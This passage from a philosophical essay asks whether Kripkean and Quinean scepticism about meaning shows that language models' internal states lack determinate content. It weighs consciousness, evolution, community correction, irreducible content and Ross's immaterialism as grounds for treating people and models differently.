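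Boghossian's own objection is that the sceptic's position implies both that truth is a real property and that it isn't. To say that a meaningful sentence fails to state a fact, the sceptic has to assume that truth is a real property and that some meaningful sentences aren't even candidates for it. But if there are no facts about meaning, there are no facts about which sentences are true, because a sentence's truth depends partly on what it means. In that case, truth isn't a real property.

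This is a good objection to someone who asserts that there are no facts about meaning. It works less well against someone who assumes there are such facts and derives an absurd result, because they needn't believe the result. It also has little force against milder claims of indeterminacy. If Putnam's permutations show only that the reference of single words isn't fixed, every sentence keeps its truth value and people can still say true things.

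The objection also doesn't affect scepticism that is limited to models. A sceptic whose own words have meaning can say without contradiction that a chatbot's internal states have none. But she can't use Kripke's or Putnam's argument to support this unless she can point to a relevant difference between herself and the chatbot.

### Consciousness

John Searle's "Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person" (1987) uses Quine's argument to reject its premise that behaviour alone determines meaning. Quine's linguist can't tell whether a speaker means a rabbit or an undetached rabbit part, but Searle replied that he knew which he himself meant, and that nobody could follow Quine's argument without grasping the difference. He concluded that if the premise implies there is no difference, the premise must be wrong.

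A follower of Quine can answer that the sentence "I mean rabbits, not rabbit parts" can also be reinterpreted, and that a chatbot can write it too. Searle can reply, as Lewis did to Putnam, that he is relying on his mental state, not on the truth of a sentence about it. He would then have to explain what makes that state about rabbits.

Terence Horgan and George Graham appeal to phenomenal intentionality, the view that consciousness gives thoughts their content. On this view, what it is like to think that a rabbit is nearby differs from what it is like to think that a rabbit part is nearby, and the thinker doesn't have to interpret the experience to know which thought she is having. Reiland counts this among the theories of mental content that the guidance constraint does not rule out.

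A drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit gives the view some support. The lines stay the same, but the viewer knows at once which animal she is seeing. Horgan and Graham can say that what the experience is like has changed. Boghossian agrees that the viewer can detect the change by introspection but denies that it is a change in the quality of her experience.

Addition is a harder case. Suppose that quaddition differs from addition only for numbers too long for anyone to take in. Jones never thinks about such numbers, so it is hard to see what in her experience would make her thought one about addition rather than quaddition. Boghossian denies that having one concept feels any different from having the other. Jones doesn't think of an exception when she adds, but someone who had learned quaddition as a simple operation might not think of one either.

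The theory must also account for unconscious states. Searle later held that an unconscious state has content only if it could become conscious. This fits beliefs a person holds even when not thinking about them, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. It fits less well with the early stages of vision, which scientists often describe as representing edges and distances, although nobody can become aware of those stages.

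If only consciousness can fix content, and models aren't conscious, then our internal states can have determinate content and theirs don't. But Kripke's and Putnam's arguments give no reason to think that models aren't conscious. It would be circular to infer that models aren't conscious from their lack of content, and then to explain that lack by saying they aren't conscious. If a model did have experiences, they might fix the content of its states even though nobody could work out that content from its activations.

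### Evolution

Tyler Burge takes representation to be a basic notion in psychology that can't be explained in other terms. As Reiland summarises his view, we inherited some of our capacities to represent things through evolution. When someone sees a stone, her mind represents it as a body, rather than as something that fits a strange category like Kripke's "tabair", because evolution selected minds to do that. Language models have no such evolutionary history.

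Boghossian objects that evolution is unlikely to have favoured any particular way of treating numbers too large for people to grasp. If so, evolution can't have settled whether Jones means addition. The objection does little to weaken Burge's claim about bodies, since mistaking a body for something else could easily be fatal.

A more general difficulty is that people learn most of their concepts. Mechanics can think about carburettors, for example, even though natural selection never favoured an ability to recognise them. If learning can give a mechanic's thoughts their content, training might do the same for a network's states. Theories that explain content by selected function already count learning as a kind of selection.

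Someone who is sceptical only about networks could reply that human learning builds on concepts that evolution supplied. A child learns what a carburettor is partly because she already represents bodies that have parts and persist when she looks away, while a network starts with random weights. This difference supports scepticism about networks only if learning can't produce content from scratch, and Burge's claim that *some* human capacities are innate doesn't imply that it can't.

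### A community that corrects its speakers

Kripke offered a third difference on Wittgenstein's behalf. On his sceptical solution, no fact about Jones makes it true that she means addition by "plus", but other people can still say that she does. It explains this by replacing truth conditions (the circumstances that would make a sentence true) with assertibility conditions (the circumstances in which people may properly assert it).

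Smith may say that Jones means addition if her answers agree with his often enough, especially on easy sums, and if her mistakes look like slips in a method he recognises. If she answers 115 to 68 + 57, that suggests she forgot to carry, but an answer of 5 suggests she is doing something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why this practice is useful with the example of a shopper who wants five apples and needs a grocer who keeps counting as she does.

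Kripke added that if we consider Jones on her own, we have no grounds for saying that she has made a mistake, because we have nothing to compare with the answer she is inclined to give. Since meaning something requires the possibility of error, he concluded that nobody could have a language in isolation from any community.

Boghossian objects, first, that Kripke only describes the conditions under which people in fact attribute meaning. At most, this shows that *our* language involves a community, not that every possible language must. Second, Smith could use a simpler condition that mentions only Jones. He may say that she means addition if she has given the sum in most cases so far. Kripke can't object that this takes the notion of a sum for granted, because the sceptic never disputed the facts of arithmetic. Smith seems to rely on this condition already. If he knows that he is drunk, he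 won't require Jones to agree with him, so her agreement mattered only because his answers are usually right.

A chatbot that adds well seems to satisfy either condition, because its answers to easy sums agree with ours and people who use it to total invoices rely on it much as they rely on the grocer. But people rely on pocket calculators too, and few would say that a calculator means addition. Kripke's account only describes our practice, so we can't use it to decide what to say about a new kind of speaker before the practice has settled.

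Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, ask what else rule-following might require. They distinguish knowing a rule and applying it, following a rule without being able to state it, and merely behaving as if following a rule, as the Earth does when it orbits the Sun. Other speakers teach a child by rewarding some uses of a word and not others. A learning algorithm does most of this teaching for a chatbot, with human feedback added later.

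Janović and Babič argue that the chatbot's weak point is self-correction. The philosopher Paul Horwich suggested that people follow rules partly because they sometimes correct their first inclination about how to use words, although he doubted that this was strictly necessary. Janović and Babič say that a language model revises its answer only when someone prompts it to, and that it has no separate layer for evaluating what it was about to accept. They also argue that it has no senses to check its words against the world.

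This is plausible for a chatbot that takes in only text and answers straight away, but less plausible for coding agents, which test their own programs, or for models that take in pictures or control robots. Chatbots still differ from people because their weights stay the same in ordinary use. A user who corrects a chatbot changes that conversation but not how it will answer the next user, whereas a child who learns that a whale isn't a fish usually remembers it.

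A philosopher who thinks a community is necessary could ask for more than correction. Claudine Verheggen, who develops an idea of Davidson's, argues that thought requires two individuals who respond to each other and to the same things around them. She thinks neither individual could understand that they might be wrong without this interaction. This requirement seems to exclude a model that has only ever received text, but it less clearly excludes a robot that discusses with its owner which cup to pick up.

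Even if a model belongs to the community, we can conclude little about its activations from the sceptical solution. Raters correct a model's answers, but nobody corrects an individual pattern of activations, just as nobody corrects an individual pattern of firing in Jones's brain. The solution may justify saying that Jones, or a chatbot, means addition, but it doesn't show that either has an inner state whose content some fact determines.

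### Content without a naturalistic basis

Another response is that people do mean addition, but no more basic fact makes this so. Boghossian gives the argument that leads to this view. He argues that if only naturalistic facts (physical and functional facts, described without mentioning meaning or content) fix what people mean, then what they mean by arithmetical words is indeterminate.

Boghossian compares the problem to an example of Stephen Schiffer's, in which a photographer tells someone, "Stand over there!" It is hard to believe that anything in the photographer's mind or surroundings determines, to the millimetre, which positions would count as obeying her. Boghossian finds it just as hard to believe that finite dispositions determine which function Jones means, when countless functions agree on every sum she is able to do.

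Other naturalistic facts don't seem to settle what Jones means either. She doesn't have causal contact with a function the way she does with rabbits. She can defer to mathematicians about difficult words, but their dispositions are finite too.

Boghossian also points out an odd consequence of the claim that dispositions do settle what a person means. Suppose that Jones's dispositions make her mean addition. Anyone who meant a function that differed from addition only for unreachable numbers would answer every sum within reach as Jones does, and so would have the same dispositions and also mean addition. No human being could then mean the other function by a word she hadn't defined in terms of other words. Lewis could explain this by saying that addition is more natural, but Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness covers both properties such as green and functions such as addition.

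Boghossian had already concluded in 1989 that content is real but irreducible, and he considered causation the greatest difficulty for this view. If Neil reaches for a glass because he believes there is wine in it, the content of his belief seems to help explain why his arm moves. But physical causes in his brain and muscles seem to be enough to explain the movement. Boghossian admitted that this problem might eventually defeat the view.

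Philosophers who think content is irreducible disagree about how closely it depends on physical facts. Some hold that two physically identical people must think the same things, even though nobody could derive their thoughts from the physical description. If Boghossian's later argument works, this view is false for determinate thoughts about arithmetic, and two physically identical people could mean different functions, as could two copies of the same model.

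If content is irreducible, an AI researcher loses the usual way of arguing for or against content in a model. She might know every activation and find that none of the facts about them determines what they represent. That wouldn't show that they represent nothing, any more than a similar result about Jones's neurons would show that Jones can't think about addition. Someone who accepts irreducible content in people but not in models needs another reason for treating them differently. People know their own thoughts and can reasonably assume that other people are like them, and this assumption is weaker for a network. But that is a reason to be uncertain about whether a model's states have content, not to deny that they do.

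### Ross's argument that thought isn't physical

James Ross went further in "Immaterial Aspects of Thought" (1992). His argument can be put like this:

1. Some thinking is determinate. When someone adds, or infers B from A and "if A, then B", she does exactly that, and not something that merely gives the same results in the cases so far.
2. No physical process is determinate in this way, because whatever it does fits several incompatible functions.
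3. So some thinking isn't a physical process.

Ross supports step 1 with a version of the self-refutation charge. If nobody ever really reasons validly, then nobody has reasoned validly to the conclusion that thinking is indeterminate. He supports step 2 with examples like quaddition.

Step 2 does not follow merely from the fact that a physical process has a finite history. That fact may show only that the history does not determine which function the process carries out. Ross must also show that the laws governing the process, its causal structure and its surroundings do not determine it either. Boghossian tries to establish the same broad claim by considering one kind of naturalistic fact after another.

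It is also unclear why a non-physical process would be any more determinate than a physical one. Kripke's sceptic can ask what makes any state, physical or not, concern addition. Ross can reply that such thinking is determinate by its nature and needs nothing further to make it so. But this reply relies on the determinacy being basic, not on the thinking being non-physical, and someone could equally say that a brain state's content is basic.

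If Ross is right, a network never adds, but only goes through a physical process that gives the right answers. The circles that Nanda and colleagues found would describe that process without making it addition. The same is true of everything that happens in Jones's neurons, so Ross's argument applies equally to brains and networks. It places people above both by assuming that people, unlike models, do some of their thinking through something other than a physical process.

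### What scepticism about models alone requires

Someone who holds any of these positions can deny that a model's states have determinate content and still accept that people's thoughts do, but only by adding a premise.

| What fixes or explains content in people | Extra premise for scepticism about models alone |
|---|---|
| **Consciousness** | Models aren't conscious, and nothing else can fix content. |
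| **Evolution** | Learning can't produce content unless it builds on capacities that evolved. |
| **A community** | Training and use don't make a model a member in the sense that matters. |
| **Nothing more basic** | Irreducible content occurs in people but not in models. |
| **Non-physical thinking** | Everything a model does is physical. |

The premise about learning looks the weakest, because a sceptic would have to explain why learning from scratch can never give a state content. The premise about community becomes harder to defend as models check their own work and share surroundings with their users. The premise about physical processes is easy to accept, but only people who already believe that some human thinking isn't physical can use it. Consciousness is therefore the most promising basis for treating people and models differently. Many people doubt that models are conscious, and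 Searle's appeal to his own case is somewhat persuasive. But a sceptic who relies on consciousness needs a theory of it, and would have to reconsider if a model turned out to be conscious.
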